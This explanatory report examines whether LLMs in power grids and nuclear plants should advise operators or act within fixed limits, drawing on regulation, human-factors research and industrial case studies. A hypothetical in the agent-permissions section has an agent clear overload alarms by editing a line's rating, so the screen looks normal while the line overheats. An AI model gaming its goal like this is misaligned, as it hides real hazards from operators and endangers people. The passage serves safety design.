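Suppose a European grid company bought an LLM that recommends which breaker to open when a line is overloaded. The LLM would probably fall outside the high-risk category if the provider sold it as a way to reduce the cost of managing congestion, but the same software, making the same recommendations, might well fall inside if the provider sold it as a way to protect lines and the people near them.

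Whether a system is high-risk also depends on the company buying it. McCann FitzGerald explains that the infrastructure category applies only where authorities have designated the operator a "critical entity" under a separate EU law, so the same system could be high-risk at a large utility and not at a small one. The draft guidelines predate the final wording of the amendment, and the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

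Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text including the July amendments). The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The oversight measures should match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy.

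That wording allows for systems that act on their own. Certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features are the only ones whose results the article requires people to verify before anyone acts on them. In the example of the overloaded line, Article 14 would permit an agent to open the breaker while an operator watches and can intervene. An agent that nobody oversaw would be hard to reconcile with the article. The duty to halt in a safe state may be demanding in a power grid, because electricity keeps flowing after the AI stops. If the AI has been balancing voltages, something else has to take over, which is the fallback that CISA also asks for.

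Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, particularly with systems that give recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticize the Act's focus on providers because the causes of automation bias also include the setting in which people work. Even if a provider puts a warning on the screen, the utility still decides how many recommendations one operator has to review in a shift.

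### American agencies leave most of the choice to operators

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in grid operations is now mainly of historical interest and, unlike NERC's reliability standards, is not binding. A year later, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, still described the technology as support for human decisions. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as giving operators real-time insights and recommendations so that they can decide faster. The document covers machine learning broadly, so it is better evidence of how grid companies think about operators than of what they think about LLMs.

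The nuclear industry has much stricter rules, but few of them were written with AI in mind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore commissioned a review from the Southwest Research Institute. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute found potential gaps in 71 of the NRC's regulatory guides, which are often more detailed than the regulations. It sorted the gaps into eight categories, the largest of which concerned periodic testing, monitoring and reporting. The guides in this category tend to be written for work done by a technician.

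AI may be allowed even where a guide doesn't cover it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, most of the NRC's requirements are that an action be completed, not that a person complete it. The regulations are similarly flexible about how plants do most calculations. The exceptions are models of a reactor's emergency cooling and of how easily its metal can fracture. The rules call for physics-based methods in those models, so a language model's unaided estimate would not qualify.

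The reviewers considered language models directly in one category, radiation safety. They noted that an LLM could keep track of regulations, recommend actions and write reports, but that the guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain tasks. An LLM that advises those professionals fits that rule more easily than one that replaces them. For safety systems, the reviewers assumed that anomalous outputs are always possible, and they wanted designs that detect unfamiliar inputs and anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading.

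In early 2025 Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, described the regulations as "fairly flexible enough" for AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*. Dennis added that it was harder to show that a system is explainable enough to meet them, and that there were few agreed standards for doing so. Many of the rules therefore wouldn't forbid a plant from giving an LLM a regulated task, but the plant would struggle to prove that it had met them. In practice, this keeps models in advisory roles until plants can provide that proof.

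The NRC has since begun replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence (SI)", which an executive order introduced on September 29, 2026 (NRC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). Both terms refer to the same technologies, so the new name doesn't mean the NRC thinks plant software has become more capable. Two weeks before the order, the agency held a public workshop that covered progress on regulatory and technical questions about AI in the nuclear sector.

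NIST, whose guides are also voluntary, plans one on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which outlined the guide in April 2026, lists deterministic behavior, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's strict requirements. LLMs are poorly suited to deterministic behavior, which means always giving the same result for the same input. Even with the randomness turned down, small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the answer.

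NIST's concept note, however, also covers AI that acts on its own. Its examples include a diagnostic assistant that gives auditable reasons for its recommendations, agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously within guardrails that engineers have tested and verified, and autonomous robots backed by deterministic fail-safe controllers. Sheh and Stanley want the finished profile to give infrastructure companies "increased confidence to deploy AI agents and tools". If the profile follows that plan, it will set out conditions under which companies might trust an agent to act, whereas the nine security agencies mostly gave reasons for caution.

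## The case that a human reviewer is not enough

The advisory arrangement depends on a reviewer noticing when the model is wrong. If reviewers often miss its errors, a system with a human in the loop may be little safer than one without, while looking much safer to managers and regulators. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic version of this worry in 1983, writing about the automatic controllers of industrial plants and aircraft.

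### The hardest tasks and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

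Taking over requires skills that only practice maintains. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, but after years of only watching, they may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation does. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have that experience.

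Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information. An operator with 15 minutes to relieve the overloaded line outside Philadelphia would have the same problem if software had been managing the grid all day.

Even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also points out that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" because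 the operator can't follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable, using the same judgment that the company thought inadequate.

This last argument applies only partly to language models. Bainbridge was writing about computers that follow fully specified rules faster than a person can. An LLM that advises a control room makes occasional recommendations, and some are much easier to check than to produce. The operator can simulate the grid with the breaker open without knowing how the model chose that breaker. Checking whether a document search like Neutron's has missed something is much harder.

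The argument about skill applies more directly. According to Bainbridge, operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and they get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". In one study that Bainbridge cites, operators even performed worse with the computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

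### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for an accident, which protects the technology at the operator's expense. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off backup pumps that had started automatically. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but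 adds that the control room gave them misleading information and that managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes. Elish explains that under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

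An operator who approved a command to open the wrong breaker could be in the same position. Legal accountability is a reasonable motive for leaving the final decision to a person, as in eGridGPT. But if the operator lacks the time or information to reject a bad recommendation, requiring their approval gives investigators someone to blame without making the grid safer.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the software. Elish thinks one reason is that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish's article is about public perceptions of fault, not legal liability. Misplaced blame doesn't cause the accident it follows, but it may make the next one more likely,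 because a company that can blame an operator has less reason to fix the system.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The policies depend on people being able to do this, and Green argues that the evidence suggests they mostly can't. He also argues that the requirement does harm by making faulty tools look acceptable. Agencies can justify adopting a tool, and vendors can justify selling it, by citing a safeguard that doesn't work, and both can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

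Green writes about government decision-making, where a bad decision may not be discovered for years. A grid operator usually finds out within minutes whether a line is still overloaded, and people who get quick feedback have a better chance of learning when to distrust a machine. Green's argument therefore applies better to nuclear paperwork, where an error can go unnoticed for decades, than to grid operation.

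### AI-written documents for nuclear reactors

Before a company can build and run a nuclear plant, it has to show a regulator that it understands the plant's risks and has them under control. Microsoft calls this process "the single biggest bottleneck" for new nuclear projects and has proposed using LLMs to write some of the licensing documents. Westinghouse, which designs reactors, has trained an AI model on its own nuclear data to support licensing. Idaho National Laboratory (2026), a US government laboratory, has partnered with the chipmaker NVIDIA and aims to use AI to deploy commercial-scale reactors "in years, not decades".

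In November 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, published Guerra and Khlaaf's *Fission for Algorithms*, which attacks these plans. One of its objections would hold even if the drafts contained no mistakes. The paper argues that the documents are only a means of getting the people responsible for a plant to understand its dangers. Engineers develop that understanding by working through what could go wrong and comparing designs. If a model writes the argument and an engineer approves it, the company has the document but may not have the understanding, which would extend the loss of skill Bainbridge described to the design office.

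Guerra and Khlaaf also expect LLMs to make mistakes. An LLM could write a convincing safety argument that misreads a dose limit or leaves out a hazard, and even an expert reviewer might miss the error if inclined to trust the machine. They predict that reviewing such text carefully enough would take more work than writing it without AI.

Some of their evidence for this is weak. They cite a study in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but it tested tools from early 2025 and didn't involve safety documents. They also cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and one of Anthropic's Claude models answered fewer than half of the short factual questions correctly, and contrast this with the 95 to 99 percent reliability they say nuclear systems need. Both models are now old, and in any case a quiz score doesn't measure how reliable a safety system is.

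A review by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman, is more useful. Guerra and Khlaaf report that it found no substantiated evidence that LLMs can properly write the arguments in a safety case, the structured document that explains why a system is acceptably safe. It also found no studies of how automating this work affects the people who supervise it, or of what the different methods cost. Graydon and Lehman conclude that people would still be involved, but in a changed role that might "set the human up to fail". The lack of studies weakens both the developers' promise of savings and Guerra and Khlaaf's prediction that careful review would cost more than it saves.

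An LLM that drafts a licensing document is only an adviser, but its errors can still be built into the plant. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, point out that the 2011 Fukushima accident was so severe partly because of decisions people made before construction began, including the height of the seawall and the location of the emergency generators. The operators on duty during the accident could not have corrected those decisions.

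The developers reply that AI only writes a first draft. Lloyd's Register, which is working with Microsoft on nuclear power for ships, describes the drafts as "ready for review and refinement". The regulator then also examines the application. In Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, the NRC says its existing rules are sufficient to manage AI in nuclear plants, and an analyst at the research firm Gartner says unregulated AI there is not a concern.

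This is a fairly good reply for routine parts of an application. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user gives the model a table of permits and asks for a similar one for a project in Pennsylvania. An engineer could check each row of the new table against the rules. But for the safety argument itself, the reply depends on review working, which the critics dispute. It also doesn't address their point about understanding, unless the engineers do the reasoning themselves and use the model only to write it up.

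### Fewer people to step in

Some officials want AI to do much more than paperwork. At an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium on December 3, 2025, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy described a future in which nuclear energy powers AI and AI shapes nuclear energy, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. Bahran estimated on one slide that AI-controlled plants would need less than five percent "human intervention during normal operations". Khlaaf called the plans "even more ambitious (and dangerous)" than earlier ones in a statement that the AI Now Institute republished.

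If people rarely touch the plant during normal operations but have to take charge in an emergency, they will face the most difficult situations with the least practice. But the percentage alone doesn't make a plant unsafe. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response and gave a pressurized water reactor as the example. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they shouldn't build the plant. A plant that also needed almost no human action in an emergency might meet that standard, though its owner would have to prove that the automatic response worked.

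Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) extend the concern to American infrastructure as a whole in *Load-Bearing*, a paper published on December 3 by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They argue that critical services are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they still struggle with. They expect AI to gradually replace human labor, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course.

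This differs from Bainbridge's concern, because the person who might have stepped in, even if out of practice, may no longer work there. It is also a forecast, since CAISO still has analysts reviewing its outages and nuclear plants mostly use LLMs to search documents. Even if the forecast is inexact, the timing matters, because a utility can switch off software in a day but may need years to train people who can run the system without it.

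Pendleton and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to act now, before changing course becomes too expensive. They propose adapting established practices for reducing the risks of new technology, and they think the current boom in AI investment can cover the cost. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI depends on, so that one failed component doesn't cause a wider outage. These measures would help even if reviewers missed every error, but they wouldn't make the model's advice more accurate.

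### Ban the model or stop counting the reviewer

People who accept all these arguments can still disagree about what to do. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in that process.

The case for a ban is strongest where the writing is also the safety analysis. It is much weaker for finding an old regulation or adapting a table, which a blanket ban would also cover. Engineers make mistakes without AI too, and a ban might reduce safety if a model would have caught some of them. The institute could reply that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to change the process. Nuclear law already works roughly this way, since a company has to demonstrate that its plant is safe. The critics would then only need to show that nobody has proven AI drafts good enough, not that the drafts are worse.

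The alternative is to keep the model, and perhaps the reviewer, but give the reviewer no credit when working out whether the system is safe. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A company that assumes its reviewer catches 90 percent of errors plans for two to get through. If the reviewer catches only half, ten do. A company that gives the reviewer no credit has to find other ways of making all 20 errors harmless, and any the reviewer catches are extra protection.

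The way nuclear plants account for uranium and plutonium is a model for stricter safeguards. If staff lose track of nuclear material, work stops until they re-establish control. A newsletter article, *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, finds no equivalent for the AI systems that now help write the industry's documents, such as a rule for stopping work when the logs of what the AI did are lost. A person reads the output, but the article says this "is not a safeguards regime".

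Green would put the safeguard before anyone starts using the tool. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A version for utilities might require a company to measure how many errors its own operators catch before it counts those operators as a protection.

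This remedy works only if the institution can refuse. Veterans of the NRC have told ProPublica that the Trump administration is limiting the agency's oversight in dangerous ways, and Guerra and Khlaaf warn that accelerated deadlines will pressure regulators to skip safety steps. An institution that is short of time and independence can approve things as uncritically as a tired operator.

Distrust of reviewers can also lead to more automation instead of less. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system started the backup pumps and the operators turned them off. Elish attributes that mistake to poor control room design, but someone else could conclude that the operators should not have been able to override the system.

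### Can better review answer the objection?

Defenders of human review say the critics have described bad review, and that companies can design it better. Several critics partly agree. Bainbridge, for example, suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. She also wrote that if operators have to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if another method is more efficient. She added that automatic systems should fail obviously, which is difficult for an LLM because its wrong answers look like its right ones.

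Elish doesn't oppose automation either, and notes that flying has become much safer with it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge, criticizes engineers for treating variation in how people work as a flaw to eliminate. It calls this variation "an indispensable asset" and argues that few of the usual remedies, such as training and procedures, would work without it. On this view, limiting a reviewer to clicking "approve" or "decline" makes poor use of a person. A better design would let the operator question the model, try other remedies and call the utility that owns the line.

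Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Licensing engineers have months to review a document, far longer than the minutes a control-room operator has to respond to an emergency. Human review should therefore work better for documents than for emergencies, provided that the company doesn't shorten the review because the AI is fast.

A company could add deliberate errors to the model's output to keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Some extra distrust of an LLM might be healthy, but the company would need to make sure that no planted error reached the equipment.

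Redesign also costs money. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A utility that bought an LLM to save its operators' time would have to use some of that time for them to practice without it.

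## The case for letting models act within fixed limits

If reviewers miss many of a model's errors, and careful review uses up the time a company hoped to save, asking a person to approve every action may not be worth it. The alternative is to let the model act on its own within fixed limits, as protective relays have done for decades. Public bodies that argue for this, usually starting with speed and workload, mostly still want a person to approve decisions. The two best-known companies to have removed human approval used a much narrower kind of AI than a language model.

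### Faster analysis and faster action

The Genesis Mission, a US government program that applies AI to science and energy, included nearly 300 projects in its first selection, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). For the grid, the department's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* sets a goal of making decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10 percent. The methods it lists are deep learning and reinforcement learning, not language models. In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions, often in a simulator, and learns which earn higher scores.

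Brookhaven National Laboratory is leading a $14.2 million Genesis project to develop GridFM, an AI model meant to simulate a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. The lab presents it mainly as a way to plan for new loads on the grid, but at the launch in September 2026, officials also talked about operating the grid in real time. According to Harrington (2026), in *Brookhaven Lab leads artificial intelligence project for energy grid innovation*, Catherine Jereza, an assistant secretary at the Department of Energy, said the model could help utilities respond to cyberattacks and make instant decisions about cutting off customers. She also said AI can reduce the need for such cuts during a heat wave by more than 50 percent, but the article gives no source for that figure.

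These statements mix faster analysis with acting without human approval. A program that simulates thousands of scenarios a second can give an operator a better recommendation sooner without taking over the decision. Relays already handle the instantaneous responses, so the remaining decisions are those people now make in minutes, such as what to do about the overloaded line near Philadelphia. Faster simulation would clearly help there. Skipping the call to PECO would save time too, but the agent might then open a breaker that PECO had good reason to keep closed.

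The case for removing approval is stronger for small adjustments made throughout the day. If an AI system proposed a change every five minutes and an operator needed two minutes to check each one, checking would take almost ten hours a day. After a few weeks of proposals that were nearly all fine, the operator would probably start approving them without looking, and the approval step would no longer catch the bad ones.

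Some plants are also short of people. Masataka Masutani, a production manager at the Japanese chemical company JSR, said that the staff who keep plants safe were aging and that there weren't enough people to replace them, according to Yokogawa (2022), a maker of industrial control systems. Pendleton and colleagues worry that AI will displace the people who could step in during an emergency, but by Masutani's account many of them are leaving anyway.

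Human operators make mistakes too, so a model doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. Models have also changed so quickly that a failure by GPT-4o is weak evidence of what a current model would do. Both points are reasons to test a model against the people who now do the job before letting it act.

### Projects called autonomous

The word "autonomous" appears often in Genesis projects, but it doesn't always mean the AI acts alone. One project, led by Georgia Tech, aims for "autonomous operations" at small nuclear reactors, which their designers expect to run with few staff and remote supervision. Its software would be an adviser in the sense used for the overloaded line. According to PNNL, the Pacific Northwest laboratory that also designed a control-room agent, the software would detect anomalies and recommend actions "under human supervision".

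The largest award in the July selection, $60 million over three years, went to a nuclear project called Prometheus. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, it aims to halve reactor development time and operating costs, using AI "with human-in-the-loop workflows". The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* uses the same phrase and also mentions software that would interpret a reactor's operating data in real time. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, describes Microsoft's partnership with the department as using AI to automate reactor control. These descriptions may be compatible. Halving operating costs would be hard without reducing the work people do, so keeping a human in the loop could mean having fewer people, each of whom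 approves more.

A geothermal project called MAESTRO gives a language model a more central role. Its engineers want to pump water through hot, fractured rock deep underground, which can produce steady power but can also set off small earthquakes. PNNL describes a language model that would coordinate specialized programs to track the fractures, predict how they will change and estimate the earthquake hazard. The site's operators would receive the results as guidance through a chat interface.

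The laboratories that work on control rooms are similarly careful. Argonne National Laboratory reports that GridMind, its assistant for grid operators, consistently produced correct results with several AI models, but an Argonne researcher says it "doesn't replace operators". The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), which developed eGridGPT, hopes for more. NLR's *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, updated in October 2026, suggests that generative AI could eventually provide "predictive online control". For the agents NLR is building now, though, the same page leaves human experts responsible for approving decisions. Less than a year earlier, NLR's slides, *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), had asked whether a chatbot could be trustworthy enough even to help operators.

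Even OATI, the vendor that built CAISO's Genie, wants the operator to stay in charge. Khuhro gives an example that suggests why. A general-purpose chatbot asked which outages affect "COI" may take the letters to mean a certificate of insurance, when a Californian operator means the California-Oregon Intertie, a link between two parts of the western grid. An operator would notice that mistake at once, but if an agent were allowed to act on its own reading of an abbreviation, a less obvious mistake could send a command to the wrong equipment.

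ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, wrote in 2026 that agentic tools are beginning to recommend operational actions and "in some cases, initiate" them. It doesn't name a plant or describe what any of these tools is allowed to do, so its statement doesn't establish how far language models have moved into live control. Two older systems that use other kinds of AI are much better documented publicly.

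### Google's data centers

In 2016 Google and its AI lab DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to save energy when cooling data centers. Human operators reviewed and carried out the recommendations. Two years later Google let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) traces the change to complaints from the operators. The operators had learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling over more equipment, but said that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

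Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how much energy the data center would use under different combinations of actions, and the system picks the combination that uses the least energy while satisfying a list of safety constraints. It discards low-confidence actions. The system sends the chosen commands to the data center, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

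The data center's operators wrote the first list of constraints. If the AI breaks one, the equipment automatically moves to a neutral state, and the software makes the transition gradual. Operators can also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. Google kept the system within a narrower range than it could have used and accepted smaller energy savings as a result.

Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency improved by 12 percent when direct control began, rising to around 30 percent nine months later. These are the company's own figures from the system's first months. They measure energy rather than safety, although Gamble and Gao say the system was operating safely and dependably.

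One of Google's operators said approvingly that "rules don't get better over time, but AI does". Efficiency rose as the system learned from more data, but this is also a difficulty for a safety engineer, because the version running in the ninth month was not the one Google had first put in charge. The fixed constraints and the local check made that easier to accept, because they didn't depend on what the AI had learned.

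### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The second system runs part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Conventional automatic control couldn't keep the liquid in one of the plant's distillation columns at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could upset the balance. Operators therefore had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, day and night.

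Yokogawa and JSR trained a reinforcement-learning system on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked its behavior against past operating data and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers couldn't explain what the system was doing, they retrained it, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

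For the next six months, the model only gave advice. Operators reviewed each proposed valve setting and manually entered the ones they accepted. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have seen about 17,000 proposals.

From January 17 to February 21, 2022, the AI controlled the valves itself for 840 hours. No operator had to take over, and all of the product met its specifications. The companies then continued the trial for most of a year before formally adopting the system (Yokogawa, 2023). It has now run for more than four years. Yoshiro Sakura, the plant's manager for production technology, says the model has caused no problems in that time and uses about 40 percent less steam than manual control did. Yokogawa sells the technology and sponsored Control Global's article, so these figures come from people with an interest in its success. But a company is unlikely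 to leave its production under the control of a system that often makes mistakes for four years.

Rules limit what the AI can do to the valves. The plant also kept its existing alarms and its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators can switch the AI off.

### What carries over to a language model

The limits would work just as well for a language model. If the control system accepts only valve openings between 30 and 45 percent, it will reject a command for 60 percent whether a reinforcement-learning system or an LLM sent it. The best argument for letting language models act is probably that engineers don't need to understand how a model produces its commands if every command the control system accepts is harmless.

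The evidence that the Yokkaichi system made good decisions within its limits doesn't carry over to LLMs. That system learned on a simulator of the one column it controlled, had a clear measure of success, and made thousands of similar decisions while people watched. An LLM learns mainly from text. It could build a record on a repetitive task, but its main appeal is that it might handle situations nobody has written a rule for, and those don't recur often enough to produce a long record.

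The right kind of limit also depends on the equipment the model controls. Engineers can often find a range of valve openings in which no setting does much harm. A fixed range doesn't help with a circuit breaker, which is either open or closed, and both are normal. Whether it is safe to open one depends on the flows in the rest of the grid at that moment, so the limit has to be a calculation, such as a power-flow simulation, that runs before each command.

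For the line near Philadelphia, PJM could let an agent open only the listed breaker at Plymouth Meeting, and only if a simulation shows no new overload and PECO expects peak demand below 8,000 megawatts. These limits would make the agent fairly safe, but an engineer could write the same conditions into a conventional program, which would apply them identically every time and couldn't be fooled by a misleading maintenance note. Loosening the conditions would make the language model more useful, but it would also make it harder to show that everything the model might do is acceptable.

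ENEOS avoided this problem by choosing its task carefully. Sakura's team didn't want to replace conventional control where it already worked, so they looked for a process that still needed frequent attention from operators. For a language model, the equivalent is likely to be a routine task that depends on reading text. CAISO's staff, for instance, reject incomplete outage requests three or four months before the work is due. An agent could send these back to their owners without asking anyone. If it returned a complete request by mistake, the owner would still have months to resubmit it.

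A language model could also influence equipment less directly. Yokogawa describes one option in which its own AI enters target values and conventional controllers adjust the equipment to meet them. If an LLM did this within a narrow range, proven controllers would still make the second-by-second corrections, though a bad target could still waste energy or spoil a product.

AI agents could also design the controller. A Genesis project team led by Johns Hopkins University plans to do this for data-center cooling, and expects the agents to cut the time needed to produce a controller from weeks to hours. The finished controller would respond in under a tenth of a second, much faster than an LLM writing out its reasoning, and would have its safety constraints built in. Engineers could test it before installing it, as they do with a relay. They would approve one design instead of thousands of actions,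 which is a much better use of their time.

### Expanding authority in stages

ISACA's advice for industrial AI resembles what Google and ENEOS did. It says a company should start with a system that only advises, compare its output with what happened, and then let it make more decisions, while keeping a tested way to return to manual control. ISACA wants a kill switch at every stage, and it wants the engineers who run a process to review any model used in it, since data scientists may approve a model without knowing what can go wrong in the plant.

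Under this plan, a company acts on the evidence it collects while the model is advising. If it never did, it would give up whatever the model could have done better. Neither CISA nor ISACA says how much evidence is enough, and the answer should depend on the action. Six months of advice provided a lot of evidence about two valves that needed adjusting every 15 minutes, but six months might include only a few overloads on a particular line.

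ISACA's advice also has a restriction that could keep many systems in the early stages. It calls for human checkpoints in anything critical to safety or production, meaning that operators have a real ability to override the system and the training and authority to use it. In a power grid, nearly every action that affects equipment is critical in this sense. If a checkpoint means approval beforehand, the agent stays an adviser. If it means an operator can intervene while the agent works, as in Google's data centers, the agent can become a controller, but only for actions slow enough for someone to stop or reverse.

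### When an agent can change a live system

The system in Yokkaichi can only adjust two valves, but a software agent with write tools and a company account may be able to do many things nobody anticipated. In May 2026, CISA and partner agencies in other countries published guidance on agentic AI. According to ISACA's summary, the agencies warned that agents give attackers more ways in, and that agents can gain privileges nobody meant to grant, behave in ways their users didn't intend, and leave too little evidence for an audit.

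Suppose a utility tells an agent to clear overload alarms as quickly as possible, and gives it an engineer's account to read the line ratings. If the account can also edit those ratings, the agent could clear an alarm by raising the line's rating in the database. The screen would look normal while the line kept heating up. Each step would be within the agent's permissions, and a limit on which breakers it could open wouldn't prevent this.

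The obvious remedy is to give the agent its own account with very few permissions, and to keep the limits on a separate system that it can't change. Google's local controllers and the interlocks in Yokkaichi work independently of the AI. Many companies will find this harder with an agent, because an agent is more useful when it can reach more systems, and each new connection is another thing to restrict. An engineer can list everything that two valves can do, but the list would be very long for an agent connected to the outage database, the grid model and the company's email.

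Limits on single actions can also miss the combined effect of several. An agent might open three breakers over an hour, each after a simulation showed that the grid would keep running, and leave the area with almost no spare capacity. A utility could cap the number of actions per hour, or have the simulation also test whether the grid would keep running if it lost another line after each action. A log of the agent's decisions, which ISACA recommends, would help investigators afterwards but wouldn't prevent the loss of spare capacity.

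The return to manual control also needs attention, particularly when the system works well. If Google's operators switch off the AI, conventional rules take over, and these don't degrade with disuse. In Yokkaichi, the AI does a job that conventional automation couldn't, so if operators switch it off, they have to control the valves themselves. In four years without problems, they have had few occasions to practice a task they used to perform 96 times a day.

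## How often do models state false things?

Published hallucination rates from tests in 2026 range from 1 percent to 92 percent. The testers used different models and questions, and they calculated the rates in different ways. A company that wants a model to advise its operators or act by itself needs to know what a rate measures before using it to estimate how many wrong answers to expect. It also needs to know what causes hallucination, so that it can tell which questions are risky to ask.

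### Facts that follow no pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each invented a different one.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces false answers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a vast body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model that has seen a million birthdays still can't work out the next person's, but it has learned what an answer looks like, so it produces a date anyway.

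The paper turns this into a theorem by comparing writing with an easier job, which is sorting plausible statements into true and false. Any language model can serve as a sorter if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

false outputs ≥ 2 × sorting errors − V/E − δ

Here "false outputs" is the share of the model's statements that are false, and "sorting errors" is the share it mislabels when sorting an even mix of true and false statements. V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. δ is small if the model produces its high-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text, and ordinary training tends to reduce it. When V/E and δ are both small, a model that sorts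 10 percent of statements wrongly will produce at least about 20 percent false statements.

Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The estimate relies on Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen once indicates how many have not been seen. If 20 of a bird-watcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts mention it.

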